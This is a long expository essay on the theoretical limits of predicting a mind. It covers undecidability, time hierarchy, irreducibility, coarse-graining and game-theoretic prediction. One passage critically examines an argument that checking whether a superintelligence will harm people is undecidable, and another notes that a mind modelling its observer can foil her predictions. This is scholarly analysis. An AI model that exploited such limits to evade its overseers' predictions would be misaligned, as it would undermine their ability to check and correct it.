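In the last row, the model is more complex than the shopkeeper. He has only two moods, good and bad. Each night there is a 10% chance that his mood changes, and he opens the shop on 80% of his good days and 30% of his bad ones. The observer can't see his mood, so she has to estimate it from the whole record of open and closed days. New records keep leading to new estimates, so an exact predictor needs infinitely many states. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) notes that the causal states of a process can even form a fractal or a continuous range.

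The same paper states that the memory required is at least as large as the information that the past carries about the future. The memory required can be considerably larger. For the shopkeeper who never takes two days off in a row, the past carries roughly 0.25 bits of information about the future, but the observer needs 0.92 bits of memory to use it.

These results set the minimum memory needed for perfect prediction, and an observer who accepts small errors can manage with less. She may also need less if she asks fewer questions. If the shopkeeper takes every Sunday off and she wants to forecast only tomorrow, she just needs to know whether today is Saturday. But statistical complexity counts only the memory she carries from day to day, not the rules for using it or the time it takes to apply them.

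### Saving time with a larger model

An observer who is short of time may need a larger model than one who has plenty. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* makes this precise with epiplexity, its measure of the structure that a limited observer can extract from data. Among all programs P that run within her time limit T, we look for the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits she would still need to record the data X exactly, given the program's predictions. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the program that minimizes the sum of the two terms.

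In Conway's Game of Life, a short rule decides which squares on a grid are "alive" at each step. An observer with enough time can predict the grid many steps ahead by applying the rule repeatedly. If she lacks the time, she can learn to recognise the shapes that keep appearing, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid, and to predict what happens when they collide. Her list of shapes and collisions saves time, but it is much longer than the rule.

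The researchers tested this idea on a simpler grid system called rule 54. They trained some neural networks to directly predict the state many steps ahead, and others to work through the steps in between. With little computing power, direct prediction worked better, and the networks using it contained more structure as computing power increased. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step method worked better, and the estimated amount of structure fell sharply. The researchers think the step-by-step networks had probably found the short rule.

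AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, may be a similar case. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning method are short, and an observer with enough time could use them to recreate the trained program. Without that time, she has to store the trained program itself, which takes megabytes.

Writing a murder mystery can also require less than predicting its ending. The author may choose the murderer first and then plant the clues. A reader who wants to predict the murderer has to reason from the clues, which the author never had to do.

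*From Entropy to Epiplexity* suggests, but doesn't prove, that there is no fixed limit to how much longer a model may have to be than the program that produced the data. It does prove that, if one-way functions exist, there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. That is very little structure, so most of the support for the claim that models may need to be larger comes from experiments and examples.

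### Are some minds uncomputable?

So far, we have assumed that some program could generate the mind's behaviour. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argues that no program could match a human mathematician. If he is right, nobody could build a complete model of a mathematician's mind. He set out the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), developing an idea that the philosopher J. R. Lucas had published in 1961.

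The argument relies on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Let F be a consistent set of axioms and rules that covers basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". F can't prove G, so G is true. Now suppose F describes everything a certain mathematician could ever establish. If she knows that F is reliable, she can see that G is true. But then she has established something F can't prove, so F doesn't describe everything she could establish. Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding isn't computation, and suggests that it depends on uncomputable physics in the brain.

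Most logicians reject the argument because the mathematician may not know that F is reliable. A full description of her reasoning could be billions of lines long, and she might be unable to tell whether it was consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that she might be a machine without being able to find out which one. Her reasoning may also be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. She can be sure only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that as well.

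In his second book, Penrose tried to avoid this objection by supposing that the mathematician knows her own reasoning is sound, then deriving a contradiction from the further assumption that she is a machine. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that knowing one's own reasoning to be sound, in the sense Penrose needs, leads to a contradiction even without assuming that one is a machine. The contradiction therefore doesn't show that she isn't a machine.

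The suggested physics is also doubtful. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that quantum states in nerve cells play a part in thought. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such states would last less than a trillionth of a second in a warm brain, far too short a time to affect thought. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute the calculation.

Even if Penrose were right, some program would still give every answer the mathematician will ever give. If she answers a million yes-or-no questions in her life, a program of about a million bits can list the answers. Uncomputability would only prevent a program from matching her on an unlimited range of questions. In practice, the observer's difficulty would again be getting and storing the list.

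In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith also argue that nobody can model the human mind, but without appealing to new physics. They reason that to build a machine as intelligent as a person, we would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how they behave. They claim that no such model is possible for a complex system like the brain. They therefore think we will never build a machine with human intelligence, or even with the general intelligence of a crow.

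They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but hold that it is too complex for us to use those laws to analyse its behaviour. They say that this is a mathematical impossibility and not just a limit of present technology. Their other examples of such impossibilities are deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops (the halting problem) and finding an exact formula for the motion of several bodies that attract one another.

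The second example weakens their case. Astronomers have no general formula for the planets' movements, but they can calculate where the planets will be centuries from now by working forward in small steps. So a system can lack an exact formula and still have a very accurate computer model. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, whereas Landgrebe and Smith support their claim about complex systems partly by noting that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought the necessary advance would never be possible, and that nobody now has a proposal for achieving it. This is evidence that the problem is very hard, but it doesn't prove that the problem can't be solved.

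Emulating a system may also be easier than predicting it. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a particular street a month from now, but their programs can produce realistic weather for that month. Similarly, an emulation of a human mind only has to behave as some person might. This helps someone building an AI more than it helps an observer, who wants to know what a particular mind will do. As with the weather, small errors in measuring a brain could grow until the observer's detailed predictions failed.

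Landgrebe and Smith also deny that machines could reach human-level intelligence without emulating the brain. One of their chapters is called "Why machines will not master human language". Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, which they learned to do from text, without a predictive model of the brain. People can dispute whether this is mastery, but it suggests that emulating the brain isn't the only way to reproduce what it does.

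If the brain obeys the known laws of physics, and computers can approximate those laws as closely as we like, then an accurate model of the brain exists in principle. The brain may still be unlearnable for an observer who can't measure it precisely enough to find that model, or computationally out of reach if she can't run the model in time. To show that the brain is un-modelable for everyone, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no program could model it accurately, even with perfect measurements and unlimited time.

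## What can an observer who has the exact program still not compute?

Suppose an observer has an exact copy of a mind's program, including its memories, and enough room to store it. Running the copy shows her everything the mind does up to the moment she stops. This may not answer a question with no time limit, such as whether the mind will ever break a promise. She may also be too slow to answer a question that has a deadline.

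### Questions with no time limit

The best-known question with no time limit is whether a program eventually halts or runs forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no method answers this correctly for every program. Suppose a program H did. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program halts when it reads its own text, and does the opposite of H's output. When D reads its own text, it runs forever if H outputs "halts" and halts if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

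Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs compute. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no method can decide for every program whether it has that property. One such property is answering "yes" to at least one question. For any program P, we can write another program that runs P and then answers "yes" to everything. This new program answers "yes" to something only if P halts, so a method for detecting the property would also solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a page.

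Both theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but neither shows that any particular program is unpredictable. For any given program, a program that prints either "yes" or "no" correctly answers whether it halts, but the difficulty is knowing which word to print. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* gives the example of a program that looks for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. For more than three centuries, nobody could tell whether it would halt, until Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem in the 1990s showed that it never does. Most programs that people write are much easier to analyse, and software tools routinely analyse and even correct them.

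Turing's machines also have an endless tape, which no real machine has. A machine with b bits of memory has at most 2^b configurations. If it runs for more than 2^b steps without outside input, it must have repeated one and will loop forever. An observer can therefore find out whether it halts by running it for that long. If the machine receives input, she can trace every configuration that any input could lead to. Both methods are practical only for tiny memories. At a billion steps a second, 2^b steps take 13 days for a memory of 50 bits and 39 billion years for one of 90 bits.

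In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) use the halting problem to argue that nobody can decide in advance whether a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, will harm people. Their proof leaves open whether we could decide this for a particular machine. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, but so could a laptop with enough memory, and its owner can still tell what most of the programs she uses will do. The proof also rules out only a checker that gives the right answer every time. A cautious checker could approve only the programs it can prove harmless, though it would reject some harmless ones too. Alfonseca and colleagues may be right that such checks work only for restricted programs, like those that schedule trains, and would exclude the machines we want for problems such as epidemics and climate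 change, but their theorem doesn't show this.

Alfonseca and colleagues also point out that even tiny programs can be hard to analyse. When they were writing, there were about 40 Turing machines with just five working states that nobody could prove would run forever. An online collaboration settled the last of the five-state machines in 2024, proving that those that halt when started on a blank tape do so within 47,176,870 steps. Six-state machines are much harder to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues mention one that halts only after more than 10^36,534 steps.

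Any question about what the mind will do within a fixed number of steps is decidable. To find out whether it will break a promise in its next trillion steps, the observer can run the copy for a trillion steps and watch, if she has enough time.

### A mind with more time than its observer

Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that even when we know we can compute something, how long it takes matters to more than just engineers. For an observer with a deadline, the running time can determine whether she can predict the mind at all.

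In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. Let t₁(n) and t₂(n) be two limits on the number of steps a Turing machine may spend on a question n symbols long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* states the theorem as follows. If

t₁(n) log t₁(n) / t₂(n) → 0 as n grows,

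then some yes-or-no problem can be solved within t₂(n) steps but not within t₁(n). The limits have to be ones that a machine can count off exactly, which includes all the usual ones, such as n² and n³.

The proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument. A machine D reads the text of a program, runs the program on that same text for up to the time limit t₂, and gives the opposite answer if the program finishes. No program that keeps to the shorter limit t₁ can always give the same answers as D, because on a long enough version of the program's text, padded with blank lines if necessary, D has time to finish running it and give the opposite answer. The logarithm in the formula allows for the extra work of running another program while counting steps.

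Now suppose a mind spends up to n³ steps on a question of n symbols, and the observer has time for only n². For a question of 1,000 symbols, the mind can take a billion steps and the observer only a million. For some minds of this kind, every program the observer could run in time gets some answers wrong, however cleverly she rewrites the mind's program. Unlike the security of the keyed responder, this result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. Legg's simple predictor avoids the problem only by taking far more time than the minds it learns to predict.

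But we can't tell from the theorem which minds are like this. A mind might count to a trillion before each answer, and an observer who had read its program could skip the counting. The wrong answers may also be rare. Because the theorem compares how quickly two time limits grow, it doesn't apply to an observer whose computer is only ten times slower than the mind.

Buying more computers may not make up for a slow one. Suppose that a tenth of a calculation consists of steps that each need the result of the one before. The observer can divide the other nine tenths among N processors, so the calculation takes

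0.1 + 0.9/N

of its original time. With a thousand processors, she finishes about 9.9 times sooner, and no number of processors will make her ten times faster. In a time-lock puzzle, nearly all the work is of this sequential kind. Computer scientists suspect that many other problems with polynomial-time solutions are also hard to divide up, but nobody has proved it.

Brains probably don't do very long sequential calculations. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, notes that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons, each of which responds in a few milliseconds. In a decision that takes one second, no more than a few hundred neurons can fire one after another. An observer with an accurate model of the brain could divide most of the work among many processors. But electronic circuits are about a million times faster than neurons, so an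 artificial mind could perform hundreds of millions of sequential steps in the same second.

### Calculations with no shortcut

The observer could save time if she found a way to skip some of the mind's steps. Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. His main examples are cellular automata, in which a grid of cells changes by a fixed rule, as in the Game of Life. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 of these "elementary" rules, which Wolfram numbers from 0 to 255.

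Rule 128 makes a cell black only if the cell and both its neighbours are black, so a block of black cells loses one cell from each end at every step. We can tell whether a cell will be black after a million steps without running the rule, by checking whether the 2,000,001 cells centred on it all start black.

Rule 30 produces patterns that look random, and Wolfram knows of no shortcut for computing them. More processors could update more cells at once, but each row would still depend on the one before. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 to anyone who could settle whether finding the nth colour in the middle column of the rule's best-known pattern always takes at least about n steps.

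Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal, which means it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. Some questions about its long-term behaviour are therefore undecidable, like the halting problem. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, use undecidability as a stand-in for irreducibility because Wolfram's definition of irreducibility is somewhat loose. For example, it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer. But undecidability concerns questions with no time limit, so it doesn't tell us how quickly we could work out the row after a million steps.

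With rule 128 and a short starting row, the work of jumping ahead t steps grows only with the number of digits in t. Rule 110 can't always have an equally good shortcut. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that it can imitate any Turing machine with no more than a polynomial slowdown, so such a shortcut would let us do exponentially long calculations in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. There might still be a weaker shortcut that cuts a million steps to a thousand. Rule 110 is also easy to predict from some starting rows. If every cell starts white, for instance, they all stay white.

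Wolfram's general claims about irreducibility are still conjectures. He concluded from computer experiments that most elementary rules with random-looking or intricate behaviour are irreducible, and he argues that irreducible systems are common in nature. His Principle of Computational Equivalence is that systems above a low threshold generally carry out computations as sophisticated as any can be. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof of irreducibility for only one elementary rule, rule 110.

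Wolfram thinks every irreducible system also contains "pockets of reducibility", regularities that let us predict some features without going through every step, so he doesn't conclude that minds are unpredictable. In his view, brains use these pockets to find their way around the world, and a bigger brain could use more of them. Such a brain might look to us like an incomprehensible computation, but Wolfram thinks we might still be able to describe what it does in terms of the regularities it relies on.

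### Leaving out the details

An observer who doesn't need every detail may be able to predict an irreducible system quickly. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this idea on all 256 elementary rules. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single cell that recorded only part of what was in it. They then looked for a new rule that would correctly predict these coarser cells. If A is the original rule, B is the new one and P is the summary, they needed

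P(A^N(x)) = B(P(x))

for every starting row x. So running the original rule for N steps and then summarising has to give the same result as summarising first and running the new rule for one step. The two must match exactly, and a close approximation doesn't count.

In one example, Israeli and Goldenfeld turned rule 146 into rule 128. Rule 146 makes a cell black if the cell and both its neighbours are black, or if the cell is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Its patterns look random, and they thought it might be irreducible. They grouped the cells in threes and recorded only whether all three were black. This works because rule 146 can produce three black cells in a row only from five in a row, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. A block is therefore all black exactly when it and the blocks on either side were all black three steps earlier. This is rule 128 applied to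 blocks, and rule 128 has a shortcut.

The summary discards details that affect the rest of the pattern. Changing one cell in rule 146 can alter an ever-wider area of the pattern, but the coarse model still correctly predicts which blocks will be all black. However, its predictions soon become uninformative because it almost always predicts "not all black". A block is all black after 30 steps only if 63 particular cells were black at the start, and the chance of this in a random starting row is about one in 9 × 10^18.

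Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They failed with rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants made by swapping left with right or black with white.

The 240 successes are less impressive than they sound, because some of the new rules are no simpler than the originals and others are trivial. Rule 110, for example, never produces the pattern white, black, white, black, white, although a starting row may contain it. If we record only whether each block of five cells has this pattern, the answer is always "no" from the first step onwards. This prediction about a universal system is correct but hardly useful, and Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial.

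Another of their examples is more informative, though artificial. Each cell holds a letter that changes by rule 110 and a digit that changes by rule 128. The letters are still hard to predict, but an observer who cares only about the digits can ignore them. In their longer paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld describe a universal automaton with 14 colours that they could summarise with four. The summary includes three kinds of lasting structure and omits the more complicated activity around them. The mathematicians who designed this automaton left part of its rule unspecified, and the summary works when cells keep their colour in the unspecified cases.

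A summary can also correspond to something we already have a word for. In rule 184, we can think of each black cell as a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. If we group the cells in pairs and count the cars in each pair, we get a coarse model of empty road, moving traffic and traffic jams.

Finding a summary may take too long. There are 2^(2^N) ways to label every possible block of N cells black or white. For blocks of seven, this is about 3.4 × 10^38, and trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 10^22 years. Israeli and Goldenfeld could search every labelling only for blocks of up to four cells. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, reached seven on a laptop with a method that abandons a labelling as soon as part of it breaks the condition. They found 56 new ways to turn one elementary rule into another,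 though many of these lead only to rules that make every cell the same colour. They found none for the 16 remaining rules, and they left open how to prove that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that the 16 failures reflect a lack of computing power. Their experiments suggest that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough, even excluding the most trivial kinds of summary, but they haven't proved this. They conclude that the system determines which summaries are valid and we can only choose among those. The valid summaries may not answer the observer's question. For example, a perfect model of the blocks may not tell her whether one particular cell will be black.

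### Guessing before the answer is ready

An observer who has neither a shortcut nor enough time to finish running a mind's program can still give a probability for each possible answer. Whether a number is prime isn't a matter of chance, but if someone picks a random thousand-digit number ending in 7, we can say before testing it that it has about a one in 920 chance of being prime.

One way to compare predictors is by the probability they give to what actually happens. For example, a predictor that gives even odds on each of ten bits gives the actual sequence a probability of one in 1,024. A predictor L "dominates" another predictor S if there is a fixed number c such that

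P_S(x₁…xₙ) ≤ c · P_L(x₁…xₙ)

for the first n bits x₁…xₙ of the true sequence, however large n is. In other words, S may do better than L by some fixed factor, but its advantage can't keep growing. An observer would ideally like a predictor that dominates every other predictor in its complexity class, meaning all those whose running time grows no faster than its own. Classes of this kind ignore constant factors, so a predictor that takes a thousand times as long as another can still be in the same class.

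No predictor can do this in general. Suppose a program produces bits that look like coin tosses. The odd-numbered bits are easy to compute. For an even number n, computing the nth bit takes g × 2^n steps, where g is the number of times we can halve n and still get a whole number (3 for n = 8). Suppose also that nobody with less time can guess that bit better than chance.

A predictor with 2 × 2^n steps for the nth bit can compute all but every eighth bit, which it has to guess. A rival with 3 × 2^n steps can also compute half of those, or one bit in every 16. After 1,600 bits, the rival will have computed 100 bits that the first predictor had to guess, so it will have given the true sequence 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, times as much probability. Its advantage will keep growing. The rival has only 1.5 times as many steps as the first predictor, so it belongs to the same class. However large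 a multiple of 2^n steps a predictor has, there is a rival with a slightly larger one.

The proof assumes that there are bits that take exactly these amounts of computation, which is plausible but unproven, like the assumption behind the keyed responder. It also leaves open whether a predictor could dominate a slower class than its own. The observer can dominate any finite list of predictors from a class with a predictor in the same class. If she runs a hundred of them and averages the probabilities they give to each sequence, her average is always at least a hundredth of the highest probability any of them gives. This takes about a hundred times as long, which is only a constant factor. She can't extend the list to the whole class, because it has infinitely many members and there is no limit to the constant factors in their running times.

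## What changes when the mind is also modelling the observer?

The minds discussed so far would mostly behave the same way whether or not anyone was predicting them. But a mind may also model its observer, as a poker player does, and change its plans when it works out what she expects. It doesn't have to be complex to defeat her this way. A one-line program can do it if it can read her predictions and do the opposite, like Legg's reversed sequence.

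Two rational players can make each other's predictions fail just by trying to win, without meaning to be contrary. This can happen even if they are equally complex and have unlimited computing power.

### Matching pennies with unknown prizes

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) describes a version of matching pennies. Two players, whom we can call Ann and Ben, each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. If the pennies match, Ben buys Ann a prize, and if they don't, Ann buys Ben one.

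Suppose first that the prize is always a dollar. If both players choose at random with even odds, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and here it is the only one. Ann can't tell which side Ben will show, but she knows the odds, and Foster and Young count knowing the odds as good prediction.

Now suppose Ben buys Ann an ice cream cone if both pennies show heads and a milk shake if both show tails. Ann buys Ben a coke if she shows heads and he shows tails, and a bag of chips if she shows tails and he shows heads. They play once a day, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

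For ten days Ben has alternated between tails and heads, so Ann expects tails on day 11. She wants to match him, and he wants to avoid a match. She decides to show tails, but if Ben is a good predictor, he foresees this and shows heads, so Ann's prediction is wrong. For any pair of definite choices, one player loses, and would have chosen differently if they had predicted the other correctly. So if both predict well, both must be choosing at random.

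A rational player chooses at random only when both sides are worth exactly the same. Suppose Ben thinks Ann will show heads with probability 0.127. He is indifferent only if

0.127 u(buy cone) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink coke) + 0.873 u(buy shake),

where u is the value he puts on each outcome. His tastes would satisfy this equation only by a remarkable coincidence. For example, if a coke is worth 1.1 to him, chips are worth 1, and buying Ann either prize costs him 1, he is indifferent only when he puts the chance of heads at exactly 20/41.

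After ten days, the game could have gone in 4^10 = 1,048,576 ways, and each leads Ben to one prediction about Ann. He can't adjust this prediction to suit his tastes, because his tastes give him no information about her. If his tastes were drawn at random from a continuous range before the game began, there is zero probability that any of these predictions makes him exactly indifferent. The same is true on every other day, so every day at least one of the players is predicting badly.

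This argument assumes that the players ignore the future. A player who looks ahead might give up a prize today to mislead the other, and Foster and Young's main theorem covers such players too. It starts with a two-person game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and in which both players use all their actions with some probability in every equilibrium. It then adds a small random amount to each payoff, drawn once from a continuous range. Each player knows the range but sees only their own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational and may learn from each other's actions in any way. They can be as patient as we like, provided they value the future less than the present. If the random amounts are small enough, with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to an equilibrium. A player "learns to predict" if the average squared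 error of their next-day forecasts shrinks to zero, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed.

The proof supposes that both players do learn to predict and derives something that has probability zero:

- At some point, both players' forecasts are nearly right for many days in a row.
- Either player can roughly break even by tossing a coin. Since their gains and losses nearly cancel, neither can expect to do much better than that.
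- If one player strongly favoured one side, the other would foresee it and win almost for certain that day. That would be much better than breaking even, so both must be choosing at random throughout this period.
- A player who does this must be indifferent between showing heads every day and showing tails every day. If we hold the rest of his payoffs fixed, at most one value of the remaining quantity makes him exactly indifferent, and a random draw has no chance of hitting it.

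The theorem depends on players pursuing even the smallest advantage. Ben shows heads for certain if heads is better by a millionth of a cent. A real person might choose almost at random between options that close, and then the proof wouldn't apply. The theorem also sets a strict standard for a good prediction. If Ann predicts that Ben is equally likely to show heads or tails when he has firmly decided on heads, her forecast counts as bad, although she could still break even by tossing a coin.

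Foster and Young point out that only the players have this difficulty, and an outside observer may find regularities in their average behaviour. For example, each player might assume that the other will show heads as often as in the past, and choose the best reply. In games like matching pennies, the share of heads over time then approaches the equilibrium share, even though the players don't learn to predict each other's next move. A spectator who knew this rule and both players' preferences could calculate every move in advance, so Ben is predictable, though not by an opponent who uses her predictions to beat him.

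### A grain of truth

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved a more encouraging theorem. In their setting, each player starts with a probability for each strategy the other might be using and updates these probabilities as the game goes on. If each gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is using, both will learn to predict each other's play. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a "grain of truth".

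The condition holds in some simple cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two players repeat this game, and each believes the other will cooperate until some unknown day or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. The best reply is a strategy of the same kind, which cooperates until the other player seems likely to defect soon, so each player's beliefs include the strategy the other actually uses. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that the condition fails if the players also consider "tit for tat", which copies the other's last move, because the best reply is then no longer among the strategies they consider.

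John Nachbar argued that the condition is hard to meet in general, and Foster and Young illustrate his objection with the ice cream game. Suppose Ann and Ben each believe that the other is tossing a coin that may be biased, and each considers every possible bias. On almost any day, Ann's estimate of Ben's bias makes one choice slightly better for her, so she makes that choice with certainty. Ben does the same. Neither is tossing a coin, so neither has given any probability to what the other is really doing. Having the players consider a longer list of strategies doesn't necessarily help, because the best reply to it is often a more complicated strategy that isn't on the list.

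### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Leike and colleagues found a large set of strategies that includes the best replies to beliefs about the set itself. The set contains every strategy a program can carry out and many that no program can. The construction uses a reflective oracle, an idea that Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano published in 2015.

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Each question consists of a program T that outputs 0 or 1, an input x and a number p. The oracle must answer

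"yes" if Pr[T(x) = 1] > p, and
"no" if Pr[T(x) = 0] > 1 − p.

In all other cases it may give either answer or choose at random. These cases occur when the probability of a 1 is exactly p, and can also occur when the program sometimes runs forever.

If the oracle could not answer at random, a program could contradict it by asking "Am I more likely to output 1 than 0?" and then outputting 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". But the oracle can choose its answer by tossing a fair coin. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer breaks the rules.

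Election forecasters face a similar problem, because a published forecast may change how people vote. In 1954 Herbert Simon showed that if the vote changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be correct after publication. A rational player's choices don't change smoothly. Ben switches from always showing heads to always showing tails when his estimate of Ann's chance of heads passes 20/41. At exactly 20/41 he is indifferent between the two, so the oracle can choose for him, with odds that make the players' predictions of each other consistent.

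To choose between two actions worth a and b on a scale from 0 to 1, a player asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

(1 + a − b)/2.

If the first action is better, this probability is above one half and the oracle must answer "yes". If the second is better, it must answer "no". If they are equally good, the player follows the oracle's answer.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, write that the 2016 paper hadn't fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. The 2025 paper proves that if all players know the rules of a repeated game and reason in this way, their play comes close to equilibrium play.

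This doesn't contradict Foster and Young. Their theorem covers payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range. Payoffs drawn this way have probability zero of being computable, whereas the players with oracles have computable payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle's free choices affect the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. The construction also avoids Nachbar's impossibility theorem because it breaks one of his conditions, that every randomized strategy has a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions the original was reasonably likely to take.

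No program can replace a reflective oracle, but one such oracle is "limit computable", meaning that a program can make a series of guesses about each answer that get closer and closer to the correct odds. Leike and colleagues' program lists all possible questions and finds consistent answers to the first k, running each program for only k steps and rounding the odds. It then adds a question and a step, and revises its earlier answers if it can't extend them. Like Gold's learner, it eventually settles down, but it can't detect when it has done so or how close its current guesses are, so it is of little use to a player who has to move by a deadline.

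The players also need to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real people, though they speculate that it might suit members of the same culture.

Even players who share an oracle can play badly if they don't know the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which one player repeats "heads, heads, tails" forever and the other always shows heads. Both could do better, but each starts out almost certain that any other behaviour would lead to permanent ruin, so neither tries anything else. They can predict what will happen while they keep to their habits, but not what would happen if they changed. One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a theory at random, weighted by its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The players then experiment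 enough to approach an equilibrium.

Two minds may also predict each other more easily if they are alike. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to describe agents that predict their own actions together with everyone else's. If such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Standard game theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy, but the prediction that both will choose alike is correct whether they cooperate or defect.

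### Observers who are part of what they observe

An observer who wants to predict a mind that is modelling her also has to predict herself, because the mind's next move depends on what she does. In the limiting case, the mind she wants to model is her own. Minsky showed that a machine can contain a complete description of itself, but keeping track of its present state is harder.

In 1995 Thomas Breuer argued that no observer can accurately measure the state of a system that includes her. *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) states his theorem as follows: if two states of the whole system leave the observer in the same state, she can't tell them apart. Suppose a clerk uses a notebook with ten tick boxes to keep an inventory of her office, which also contains two lamps. The notebook can be in 1,024 states and the whole office, including the notebook,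 in 4,096, so every pattern of ticks is compatible with four states of the lamps. She can use two of the boxes to record which lamps are on, and the record will be right as long as she keeps it up to date. But if a lamp fails and the ticks stay the same, nothing in the notebook can show that the record is wrong. A bigger notebook wouldn't help, because it would be part of the office too.

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert proved a limit on what two observers can infer about each other. He considers inference devices, which can be set to a question and answer yes or no. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a device with a lamp that lights for "yes" and stays off for "no". Ann sets hers to "Is Ben's lamp on?" and Ben sets his to "Is Ann's lamp off?" Ann's device is right only if the lamps match, and Ben's only if they differ, so this is matching pennies again. One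 device must be wrong, however fast it is and however much information it has.

Wolpert's general theorem is that no two "distinguishable" devices can infer each other, meaning devices for which any setting of one can occur together with any setting of the other. The theorem allows Ann's device to always be right about Ben's, as long as his isn't always right about hers. Two devices can also infer each other if setting one restricts how the other can be set. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) considers a stronger kind of inference, in which one device can work out what the other would answer in each of its settings. No two devices can do this to each other, even if they aren't distinguishable.

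Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, claims that an agent can't in general compute how far ahead its own predictions will stay accurate. The paper starts from the well-known fact that small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems. If the initial error is ε, the tolerance is δ, the growth rate is λ and C is a constant, accurate prediction lasts no longer than

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/(Cε)).

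For example, if errors double every three days, an initial error of a millionth of the tolerance grows to the full tolerance in about 60 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about 30 days.

Ganguly only sketches the proof of the main claim. He relates computing the limit to the halting problem and to Gödel's theorem that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, but doesn't show that an agent who could compute the limit could also solve either problem. The formula also counts against the argument, because an agent that knows λ and C can use it to calculate a latest possible date for the limit and needs to check its predictions only until then, whereas the halting problem has no time limit. An agent that doesn't know these numbers may be unable to compute its limit in every possible environment, but that would need a separate proof. Ganguly doesn't claim any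 new results about incompleteness or chaos, and the paper adds little to the older theorems.

### When the feedback disappears

Whether an observer can predict a mind therefore depends on her access, observations, storage, computing time and tolerance, and also on whether the mind can find out what she expects and would then have a reason to act differently.

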